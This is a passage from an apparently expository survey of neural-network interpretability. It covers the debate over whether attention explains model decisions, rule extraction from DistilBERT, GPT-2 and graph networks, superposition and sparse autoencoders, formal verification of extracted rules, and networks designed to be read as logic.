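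Attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have many attention heads in each layer.

The shuffling argument applies to attention-based networks as well as fully connected ones. Models like BERT, an early Transformer for language, learn a separate vector for every position in a text, so if we shuffled the word order of every text in the same way and trained such a model from scratch, it would learn equally well. Attention's advantage is that its weights refer to words, which people already understand. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a high weight on a word shows that the word decided the answer.

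In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with how sensitive the output was to each word, using networks that read a text in both directions before applying attention. The average agreement was about 0.37 for movie reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

They also searched for different attention weights that would give the same answer. For one negative review, the network gave high attention to the word "waste". Weights that gave high attention to "was" led to practically the same output, so presenting either word as the reason for the output would be misleading.

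A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three words have values of 5, 5 and 1:

| Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 3.8 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5 + 3 + 0.3 = 3.8 |

The first two words have the same value, so shifting attention between them doesn't change the output. A word with a value of zero contributes nothing, however high its attention weight.

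*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports a similar problem in tests that removed words' attention weights. Removing a higher weight often had more effect than removing a lower one, but in many cases removing even the highest weight had little effect. Changing the model's decision often required removing so many weights that the list of corresponding words would be too long to serve as an explanation.

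Wiegreffe and Pinter disagreed with Jain and Wallace's conclusion, partly because the pair had chosen new attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A network learns its attention together with everything else, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to give similar answers with different attention. When they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, the original weights helped it more than the altered ones. According to AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they concluded that how well attention explains a decision depends on the task and dataset, and advised researchers to test it in each case.

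Jain and Wallace's own results partly support this. When they replaced the reading network with one that handled each word separately, agreement rose from about 0.37 to 0.65 for movie reviews and from about 0.1 to 0.65 for newsgroup posts. If a network mixes the words before weighting them, the weight at "waste" also applies to information from the rest of the sentence. Transformers mix words in every layer, so their later layers have this problem too.

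*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that attention gives a partial but useful signal that researchers need to test by removing heads. They describe heads in BERT with recognizable roles, such as linking verbs to their objects. But when researchers removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time, most removals had little effect on performance, and the heads with the highest attention weights were not always the most important.

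Researchers now often look beyond the attention weights of a single head, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names two methods for this that have become standard. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how information from each word spreads through the network. Relevance propagation divides the final score among the inputs by working backward through both the attention and the fully connected layers. Attention weights are a good source of hypotheses about which words matter, but those hypotheses still need to be tested.

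### Rules for a language model

Geng and colleagues applied the October version of NeuroLogic to the outputs of each layer of DistilBERT, without using attention weights. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT with six layers and about 66 million parameters. Their model classifies tweets as anger, joy, optimism or sadness with 80.59% accuracy.

They grounded the predicates by masking words. If hiding "sad" at the end of a tweet made a clause false, they recorded "sad, at the end" as one of the things the clause depends on. The table shows some of the words they found for the main sadness clause in each layer:

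| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Words for sadness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | the, i, of, when |
| 2 | 43.70% | i, user, a, is |
| 3 | 62.84% | it, you, so, but |
| 4 | 66.92% | sad, in, the, think |
| 5 | 78.89% | sad, depression, me, at |
| 6 | 80.58% | sad, lost, depression, sadness |

Geng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from grammar to meaning. That fits the later layers, but the evidence from the first layer is weak. About 39% of the test tweets are labeled "anger", so always answering "anger" would be as accurate as the first layer's rules. We therefore learn little about how the model recognizes sadness from the words that affect these rules.

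The result for layer 6 is impressive, but it is for accuracy, and fidelity could be lower. Layer 6 is also the last layer before the classifier, so most of the network's computation has already happened by then.

The rules lose much of their accuracy when they refer to words instead of neurons. For sadness, the word-based rules have an F1 score of 0.499. They do better than EmoLex, a dictionary of emotional words, which scores 0.297, but they are far from fully describing the model's behavior.

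Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules from the attention heads themselves. They used GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, and looked for three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule predicts something when two items occur in order, such as a Canadian city followed later by "speaks", which makes "English" more likely.
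- An absence rule makes a prediction less likely. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" counts against "English".
- A counting rule depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the studied features fairly well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. The test was also rather easy because it only compared texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all, whereas a threshold in a logical rule also has to handle the texts in between.

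Absence rules were common even in the first layer, but NOT was rare in the DistilBERT rules. Although the two models differ, this contrast adds to the suspicion that ranking neurons by purity keeps NOT out of the rules.

Friedman and colleagues can translate the first layer's rules directly into words because each input to that layer corresponds to a word or part of a word. To describe the rules of later layers, they have to ignore the fully connected layers in between, so those descriptions are incomplete.

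Attention-based image networks aren't easy to interpret either. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) found it harder to extract rules from image Transformers than from convolutional networks, because the Transformers lack separate detectors for individual concepts.

### Neighborhoods in a graph

Graph neural networks have a different built-in structure, based on connections between nodes. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are connections. In each layer, a node combines its own numbers with those of its direct neighbors, so after two layers its activations depend only on nodes up to two steps away.

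*LogicXGNN* uses this to build predicates that record both which of a node's activations reach their thresholds and the shape of the node's neighborhood. The program can then show a user real pieces of molecules that satisfy a predicate. In a small demonstration, the final rule was that a graph belongs to class 1 if any of its nodes has exactly two connections.

A network's built-in structure helps with interpretation only if the method's explanations fit that structure. GraphTrail, an earlier method, had a fidelity of 66% on a dataset of molecules, measured on abstract concepts. But none of the molecular pieces it presented as explanations was chemically valid, and none occurred in the data. *LogicXGNN* therefore measures fidelity on the final explanations shown to users. It scored more than 20% higher on this measure than earlier methods on average, and it ran 10 to 100 times faster.

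### The fully connected layers inside Transformers

Every standard Transformer layer also contains a small fully connected network, often called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In DistilBERT, it expands each word's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them back to 768. This takes about 4.7 million weights per layer, compared with about 2.4 million for attention.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes fully connected layers as particularly hard to interpret. The number of weights is only part of the reason, since the layer reuses the same weights for every word, much as a convolution reuses a filter. A larger problem is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

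For example, two numbers can represent three features:

| Feature present | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Water | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect water, the next layer can multiply the first number by −0.5 and the second by −0.87 and add the results. The sum is about 1 for water and −0.5 for fur or wheels, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. Similar sums detect the other two features. If fur and wheels occur together, their sums are each about 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three features occur together, the numbers cancel out and every sum is about zero. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur at the same time.

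This is a problem for hidden predicates about single neurons. No predicate of the form "this number is at least $t$" separates water from the other two features, so the best possible purity for water is only 1. A method that ranks neurons by purity would therefore miss water, even though the next layer can detect it perfectly.

Superposition also occurs in convolutional layers. Padalkar and colleagues had to give some of VGG-16's filters several labels, such as cabinets and doors. But a filter's activation map shows which part of an image caused the response.

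### Making these layers readable

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer that people can read more easily. It learns to produce the same output $y$ from the same input $x$, but with many more hidden neurons:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training penalizes the transcoder for the difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ and for having many neurons on at once. Each feature can then have its own neuron instead of sharing a few neurons with other features. A closely related tool, the sparse autoencoder, uses the same formulas to reproduce a layer's activations instead of its computation. Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features for their rules.

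Sawant and Krejčí give an example in which a feature that responds to Michael Jordan and one that responds to sport together activate a feature for a discussion about basketball. This is close to a logical rule with two hidden predicates.

The drawbacks are size and accuracy. Sparse autoencoders can be 32 times as wide as the activations they analyze, which for DistilBERT's 768 numbers would mean 24,576 features. For the largest models, Sawant and Krejčí mention estimates of tens to hundreds of millions of features. A transcoder only approximates the original layer, so an explanation of the transcoder may not be true of the layer.

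Bilinear layers take another approach, which is to change the network before training. They have no ReLU. Each hidden neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. If the sums are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, the result is

$$(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$$

This formula holds for every input, so we can read it from the weights without running the layer on any data. A ReLU network, by contrast, has a different formula for each activation region.

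The formula can still be long. With 784 pixels, there are 307,720 possible squares and products of two pixels. A standard method from linear algebra, eigendecomposition, rewrites the formula as

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,(u_k \cdot x)^2$$

Each $u_k$ is a template with one weight per pixel, and $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly the template raises or lowers the output. If a few templates have much larger values of $\lambda_k$ than the rest, a person can focus on those. But bilinear layers don't help interpret a ReLU network already in use, and the formula for a stack of several bilinear layers is much more complicated.

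### Where fully connected networks are easier to read

In a table of patient data, it makes no difference whether the age column is next to the cholesterol column, so convolutions offer no advantage, and the column names already identify each input. In the iris network, the first layer has only 4 × 12 = 48 weights, and each of its predicates is exactly a half-space in four named measurements.

Verifiers can also prove properties of small ReLU networks, as they did for the breast cancer classifier. Such proofs rely on the network being linear for any fixed activation pattern. This also holds for convolutional ReLU networks, because a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. It doesn't hold for attention, which multiplies numbers that all depend on the input and also uses exponentials.

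Nor do the rule extraction results show that fully connected networks give less accurate rules:

| Network and task | Where the rules read the network | Rule accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 10 digits | First hidden layer | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| VGG-16, 10 kinds of room | Last convolutional layer | 42% | 70% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | Inputs of the final layer | 71.3% | 76.1% |
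| DistilBERT, 4 emotions | First layer | 38.9% | 80.6% |
| DistilBERT, 4 emotions | Last layer | 80.6% | 80.6% |

The tasks and methods differ too much to rank the architectures. A fair test would train several architectures on the same task and extract rules from each with the same method. Still, the two DistilBERT rows show that the choice of layer can greatly affect results within one network, and the digit rules did fairly well despite using the first hidden layer.

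The claim that fully connected networks are harder to interpret applies mainly to images and text, where people need to connect a neuron to a place or a word, and a fully connected layer does not provide that connection. Most of this disadvantage disappears when the inputs are few and already have names.

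## How can one tell whether a rule describes what the network does?

A rule can match a network in three senses. It may agree with the network on a dataset, which is what fidelity measures. It may hold for every possible input. And its conditions may cause the network's prediction, so that changing them would change the prediction.

Agreement on a dataset guarantees neither of the other two. Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one score:

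$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$$

$$\text{score} = 1 \times A + 0 \times B + 0 \times C - 0.5$$

It predicts class 1 if the score is above zero. Suppose the dataset contains only the inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The network assigns the last two to class 1, and each of these rules picks out exactly those two:

| Rule | Agrees on the dataset? | Holds for every input? | Does changing the neuron change the answer? |
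|---|---|---|---|
| IF B ≥ 1 THEN class 1 | Yes | No | No |
| IF C ≥ 2 THEN class 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| IF A ≥ 1 THEN class 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule about B works only because the two inputs happen to be equal in the data. For (0, 1), B is 1 but the score is −0.5. The rule about C has no exceptions, since C is always twice A, but the output doesn't depend on C. All three rules have a fidelity of 100%, so fidelity can't distinguish them.

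### Searching for a counterexample

To find out whether a rule holds for every input, researchers use a verifier. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues used one called Marabou to check neural activation patterns (NAPs), which list the neurons that are consistently on or off for a class. To prove that every input following the pattern for the digit 1 gets the answer 1, Marabou looks for an exception:

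1. It writes every weighted sum in the network as a linear equation, with the pixels as unknowns.
2. If the pattern requires a neuron to be on, its activation must equal its sum, and the sum can't be negative. If the pattern requires it to be off, its activation must be zero, and the sum can't be positive.
3. Neurons outside the pattern keep their ReLU, so the program has to consider both states.
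4. It adds the condition that some other digit, such as 7, scores at least as high as 1.
5. It searches for pixel values that meet all the conditions. If there are none, no input that follows the pattern can get the answer 7.

The program repeats this for each of the other digits. The search extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear conditions that adjusts variables until none violates a condition. Patterns speed up the search because the program doesn't have to consider separate cases for a neuron whose state is fixed. The pattern for 0 discussed earlier fixed 751 of a network's 1,024 neurons, which leaves 273 to work out.

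For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, the proof showed that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) follow it. Earlier proofs usually covered only small neighborhoods around known images. In the competition benchmarks that Geng and colleagues used, no pixel could change by more than 0.05. Any two images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so these neighborhoods contained none of the test images.

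Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But the proof only concerns the network's output, so the pattern may include scribbles that the network classifies as a 1 but no person would read as one.

They also proved that at δ = 0.99 no input can follow the patterns of two digits. For some pairs this is obvious, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it off. They used Marabou to check the rest. By the paper's counts, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images follow the pattern of their own digit and 24 follow that of another. The remaining 2,161 follow none, so the patterns don't explain the network's answer for about a fifth of the images.

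At δ = 1.00, the patterns have fewer conditions, and Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits. The network gives such an input only one answer, so at least one of the two patterns doesn't guarantee its digit. This is true of every pair, so at most one of the ten patterns can be a correct rule. The problem would be hard to detect from test images alone, because each pattern covers between 96% and 99% of its digit's test images and at most 32 images of other digits.

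### Proofs of Prophecy's rules

Gopinath and colleagues used Marabou to check two of the MNIST rules that their tool, Prophecy, had learned. Marabou proved the rule for 5, which has 12 thresholds on the network's ten outputs, in 15 seconds. The rule for 2 consists of 15 on-off states in the layer before the outputs. In a 20-minute check, Marabou proved that inputs satisfying this rule can't be classified as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

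Both proofs cover only some of the inputs that satisfy the rule. Prophecy first collects the training images that satisfy it and records the lowest and highest value of every pixel and of every neuron in the layer. Marabou then considers only inputs within these ranges. If the proof fails, Prophecy fixes the neurons to their values for a single image and tries again. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels to their values for that image. This last attempt always succeeds because it amounts to running the network on one image. A report that Prophecy "proved" a rule is therefore informative only if it also states which inputs the proof covers.

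The 15-second proof was also easy. The rule requires the output for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other output except the one for 9 to be below 1,800, so eight of the nine comparisons are simple arithmetic. The output for 9 may be as high as 2,664, so the thresholds alone would allow the network to answer 9. The proof rules out that answer only within the recorded ranges.

A complete proof of the rule for 2 may be impossible. About 5% of the test images that satisfied the rule weren't correctly classified as a 2. If the network classified even one of them as something other than a 2, the full rule is false.

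Patterns can also reduce the computation needed for other proofs. Suppose engineers want to prove that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away. Gopinath and colleagues suggest finding a pattern in a middle layer that guarantees the output "clear of conflict". One proof then shows that distant aircraft always produce the pattern, and another shows that the pattern always leads to that output. Each proof involves only part of the network, and the second can be reused.

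### Why checking rules is hard

Wurm's result that checking a rule on a ReLU network is co-NP-complete comes from a link to logic puzzles. Each puzzle has a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ OR $x_2$ OR NOT $x_3$", and the task is to make all of them true at once. Wurm shows how to turn any such puzzle into a small network. Its inputs are the variables, and it computes a number $c_i$ for each clause, which is 1 if the clause is true and can't be higher. With $q$ clauses, the output is

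$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_q - (q - 1))$$

For three clauses, the output is 3 − 2 = 1 if all are true and 2 − 2 = 0 if only two are. The rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A program that could quickly check any rule on any network could therefore quickly settle every puzzle of this kind, which no known program can do.

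The result applies to rules about ranges, weighted sums and M-of-N conditions. It also applies to monotonicity rules, such as "a higher income never turns an approved loan into a rejected one". All of these rules relate the input to the output. Rules about hidden neurons are no easier in general, since the layers after those neurons form a ReLU network of their own.

Rules that fix the state of every neuron are the easiest to check, because the proof takes only linear arithmetic. But they tend to be the least useful, because each often covers just one training example.

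Checking whether a set of rules contradicts itself is also hard in general, but it is trivial for monotonicity rules. They never contradict one another, because a network that gives the same output for every input obeys all of them.

Wurm also proves that, unless a ReLU network's output is constant, no finite set of range, weighted-sum or M-of-N rules can determine its exact output everywhere. Wherever the output changes with the input, another network can give slightly different outputs and still satisfy every rule. Aytekin's exact trees avoid this limit because their leaves contain formulas instead of fixed values. The limit matters less for classifiers, where users mostly care which class the network predicts.

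### Changing a neuron to test a cause

A proof can't show that a rule names a cause, as the rule about C demonstrates. For that, researchers have to set a neuron's activation themselves, run the remaining layers and see whether the answer changes as the rule predicts. Take the rule "IF neuron 5 reaches 2 THEN class 1". There are two ways to test it:

- Lower the neuron below 2 for an input in class 1. If no other clause applies, the network should stop answering class 1.
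- Raise the neuron to 2 for an input in another class. The network should switch to class 1.

The two tests can give different results. In the four-neuron example from the section on finding important neurons, removing either Copy 1 or Unused changed no answers, although the score depends on Copy 1 and its twin, Copy 2, and not on Unused. Raising Copy 1 and Unused does tell them apart:

| Neuron | Lowered to 0 for an input in class 1 | Raised to 1 for any other input |
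|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Score falls from 2.5 to 0.5, still class 1 | Score rises from −1.5 to 0.5, now class 1 |
| Unused | Score stays at 2.5, still class 1 | Score stays at −1.5, still not class 1 |

Gradually raising a neuron's activation also tests the rule's threshold. The score passes zero when Copy 1 reaches 0.75. The data contain only activations of 0 and 1, so a method that tries only recorded values as thresholds would choose 1. The rule would then have perfect fidelity but the wrong threshold.

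Like zero ablation, these tests can put the network into states it never reaches by itself. For example, no input turns on Copy 1 without Copy 2. A more realistic test records the activations of all the neurons in a clause on an input that satisfies the clause, then inserts them while the network processes an input that doesn't. As with ablation, the result also needs to be compared with the result for randomly chosen neurons.

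Much of the existing evidence doesn't quite test whether a rule describes what the network does. The masking experiments with NeuroLogic show what a predicate responds to, but not whether the network uses it. Ablation studies change neurons, but they usually measure how much a neuron matters rather than whether a particular threshold or combination predicts the answer. Gopinath and colleagues describe intervention as a separate step that researchers who read concepts from activations need to take before claiming a causal link. A proof or a high fidelity score doesn't replace that step.

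### Does the rule describe the network or the data?

Rules can have high fidelity without containing any information about the network, which made the high scores on the train drawings hard to interpret. But rules that only give the correct answers reproduce none of the network's mistakes, so measuring agreement on those mistakes alone would distinguish them from rules that describe the network.

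Another check is to extract rules from several networks that solve the same task in different ways and see whether the rules reveal those differences. In Ferreira and colleagues' traffic-signal experiment, rules built from activations did, but rules built from image labels didn't. The benchmark results are less encouraging, because using the hidden layers barely raised CGXPLAIN's fidelity.

Rules can also change when researchers retrain the network. In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) measured how often the same concepts appeared in the rules from different training runs. Consistency ranged from 26% to 100%, depending on the task and the type of network, and from 21% to 72% for ordinary decision trees, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks. A low score can mean that the networks learned different things, or that several rules fit equally well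 and the extraction program picked among them more or less at random. Rerunning the program on the same network would distinguish between these explanations. CGXPLAIN produced consistent rules in this test, but ECLAIRE did not.

The extracted rules also depend on the choice of layer and threshold. The rules for DistilBERT's first layer give a very different picture of the model from those for its last. With NAPs, lowering δ from 1.00 to 0.99 turned ten overlapping patterns into ten separate ones. A rule that holds under small changes to such settings is more likely to reflect the network than one that requires an exact value.

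### The case against rules for inner layers

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, raised a more basic doubt, which is that short and accurate rules for inner neurons may not exist. They tried to predict when each neuron reaches a threshold from the neurons in the layer before. Their program sorts a neuron's inputs by the size of their weights and tries every rule of the form "at least M of the top N". It then chooses the rule $R$ with the lowest value of

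$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R)$$

$E$ is the share of examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree. $C$ measures the length of the rule in disjunctive normal form on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, and a higher β favors shorter rules. For one neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the most complex choice was "at least 5 of 13", which would have 6,435 conditions in this form. With a mild penalty, the program chose "at least 3 of 4", which has 12. A heavy penalty left a single condition. (The paper gives the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but a comparison with its tables suggests that they are really 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%.)

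The main tests used MNIST networks with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 128 neurons and an output layer. In the two networks trained the usual way, the 128-neuron layer gave the worst results, and no penalty produced rules that were both short and accurate. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many of the layer's inputs individually matter too little to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. Towell and Shavlik warned about the same problem in 1993.

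The output layer was much easier to describe:

| Images | Agreement, no penalty | Complexity | Agreement, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Digits | 99.6% | 0.70 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

These percentages make the rules look slightly better than they are. Each rule describes one output neuron, and with ten equally common digits, a rule that always predicts the neuron is off would be right about 90% of the time. If ten rules are each wrong on 1.3% of the images, at least one rule could be wrong on up to 13% of them.

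The result also depends on how the network is trained. In a third network, the first three layers learned to reconstruct images before the output layer was trained. Its 128-neuron layer was easier to describe, but no rule of any length was accurate for its output layer.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also tried 1,000 adversarial images. The network classified none of them correctly, but the rules for its output layer got 376 right. The researchers present this as a possible advantage, since the rules may be harder to fool. But the rules gave a different answer from the network on at least those 376 images, so they failed to explain what the network did there.

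Two later methods, NeuroLogic and Prophecy, partly avoid the objection by connecting a hidden layer directly to the final answer, so they don't need a rule for every neuron in between. NeuroLogic's rules for the first hidden layer of an MNIST network matched the network on roughly 87% to 92% of the test images, which is better than one might expect from the 2020 study, but they needed over 1,600 clauses per digit. Its short rules in the benchmark used the last hidden layer, where Odense and d'Avila Garcez had also found good rules.

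The objection therefore still holds for rules meant to be short, accurate descriptions of neurons deep inside a large network. Superposition may be part of the reason, because a short rule about a few neurons can't describe a feature spread over many. Smaller networks are more promising. In a fully connected network that rates cars, with layers of 16 and 8 neurons, the 2020 method reached about 90% agreement in the first layer and 98.6% in the second. A slower search for the best possible rules did only slightly better, so the simple search was probably not the main obstacle there.

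### Networks designed to be read as rules

Another approach is to build the network so that people can read its rules directly. This doesn't help with a network already in use, and it usually makes the network somewhat less accurate or limits the kinds of input it can take.

The Logic Explained Networks of Ciravegna and colleagues take named concepts as inputs, each with a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes most weights toward zero so that only a few concepts affect the output. The method then rounds the concepts and outputs to true or false, lists the combinations that occur, and joins them into a rule. One network that sorts digits into odd and even gave the rule "even if it is not 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9".

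Despite the name, the rules aren't exact, because the network uses the full values and the rules only use the rounded ones. These are the results for the version that Ciravegna and colleagues consider the best compromise:

| Task | Network accuracy | Fidelity of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of intensive-care patients | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Whether a country is an electoral democracy | 90.4% | 94.7% |
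| Odd or even digits | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 200 bird species | 92.2% | 95.2% |

In another version, every neuron corresponds to a readable formula, but fidelity was only between 52% and 77%. The method also needs concepts, which is a serious restriction. For the digits and birds, a separate convolutional network first had to recognize the concepts in the images, and the rules don't explain how that network recognizes them.

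Neural DNF models have one layer of AND neurons followed by one layer of OR neurons. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, use inputs of 1 for true and −1 for false. An AND neuron computes

$$y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

where tanh turns large positive numbers into almost 1 and large negative numbers into almost −1. With three weights of 6, the bias is 6 − 18 = −12. The total is 6 if all three inputs are true and −6 if one is false, so the neuron behaves like an AND.

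Training rarely gives equal weights, so afterwards the program sets every weight whose magnitude is above a cutoff to 6 or −6 and the rest to zero. This can change what the neuron computes. With weights of 6, 2 and 2, the bias is −4, and the neuron is positive when $x_1$ is true and at least one of the other two is. A low cutoff turns this into "$x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND $x_3$" and a high one into "$x_1$", neither of which is correct. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) attributes the loss to this mismatch, since the cutoff ignores the relative importance of the inputs. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and Baugh, 2025) reduces the loss by splitting such neurons. In this example, the correct split is "$x_1$ AND $x_2$" and "$x_1$ AND $x_3$".

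In the earlier experiments by Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, the network identified up to 200 bird species perfectly, but the extracted rules became less accurate with more than 20 species. The task was easier than the perfect score suggests, because the researchers had given all birds of a species the same list of attributes, including those in the test set. The network did much worse on a task with 22 types of fault in written reports. Its F1 score was around 0.45 early in training and fell to about 0.09 as the program forced the neurons to behave like AND and OR. An ordinary network scored 0.545 on the same task.

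Łukasiewicz networks can be exact. They use a logic in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1:

- NOT $x$ is $1 - x$.
- $x$ AND $y$ is $\max(0,\; x + y - 1)$.
- $x$ OR $y$ is $\min(1,\; x + y)$.

If $x$ is 0.8 and $y$ is 0.7, "$x$ AND $y$" is 0.5 and "$x$ OR $y$" is 1. A neuron that limits its output to the range 0 to 1 can compute these formulas directly. For example, weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a bias of −1 give exactly "$x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND NOT $x_3$". The difficulty is training a network whose weights all end up at −1, 0 or 1 and whose biases fit the logic.

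*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compared three methods on six small datasets, each with two classes. The best method for each dataset had an average accuracy of only 60% to 71%. On MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots, one run gave an exact formula with 97.2% accuracy, but the same method averaged 71.4% over ten runs. The formula was NOT (body shape OR jacket color), where each name stands for one particular shape or color.

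Leandro attributes the formula's errors to noise in the data, but the published definition of the task suggests another reason. MONK-3 also accepts any robot with a green jacket and a sword. If the formula refers to octagonal bodies and blue jackets, it wrongly rejects 12 of the 432 test robots, or 2.8%. The formula would then describe the network perfectly but miss part of the rule the network was supposed to learn.
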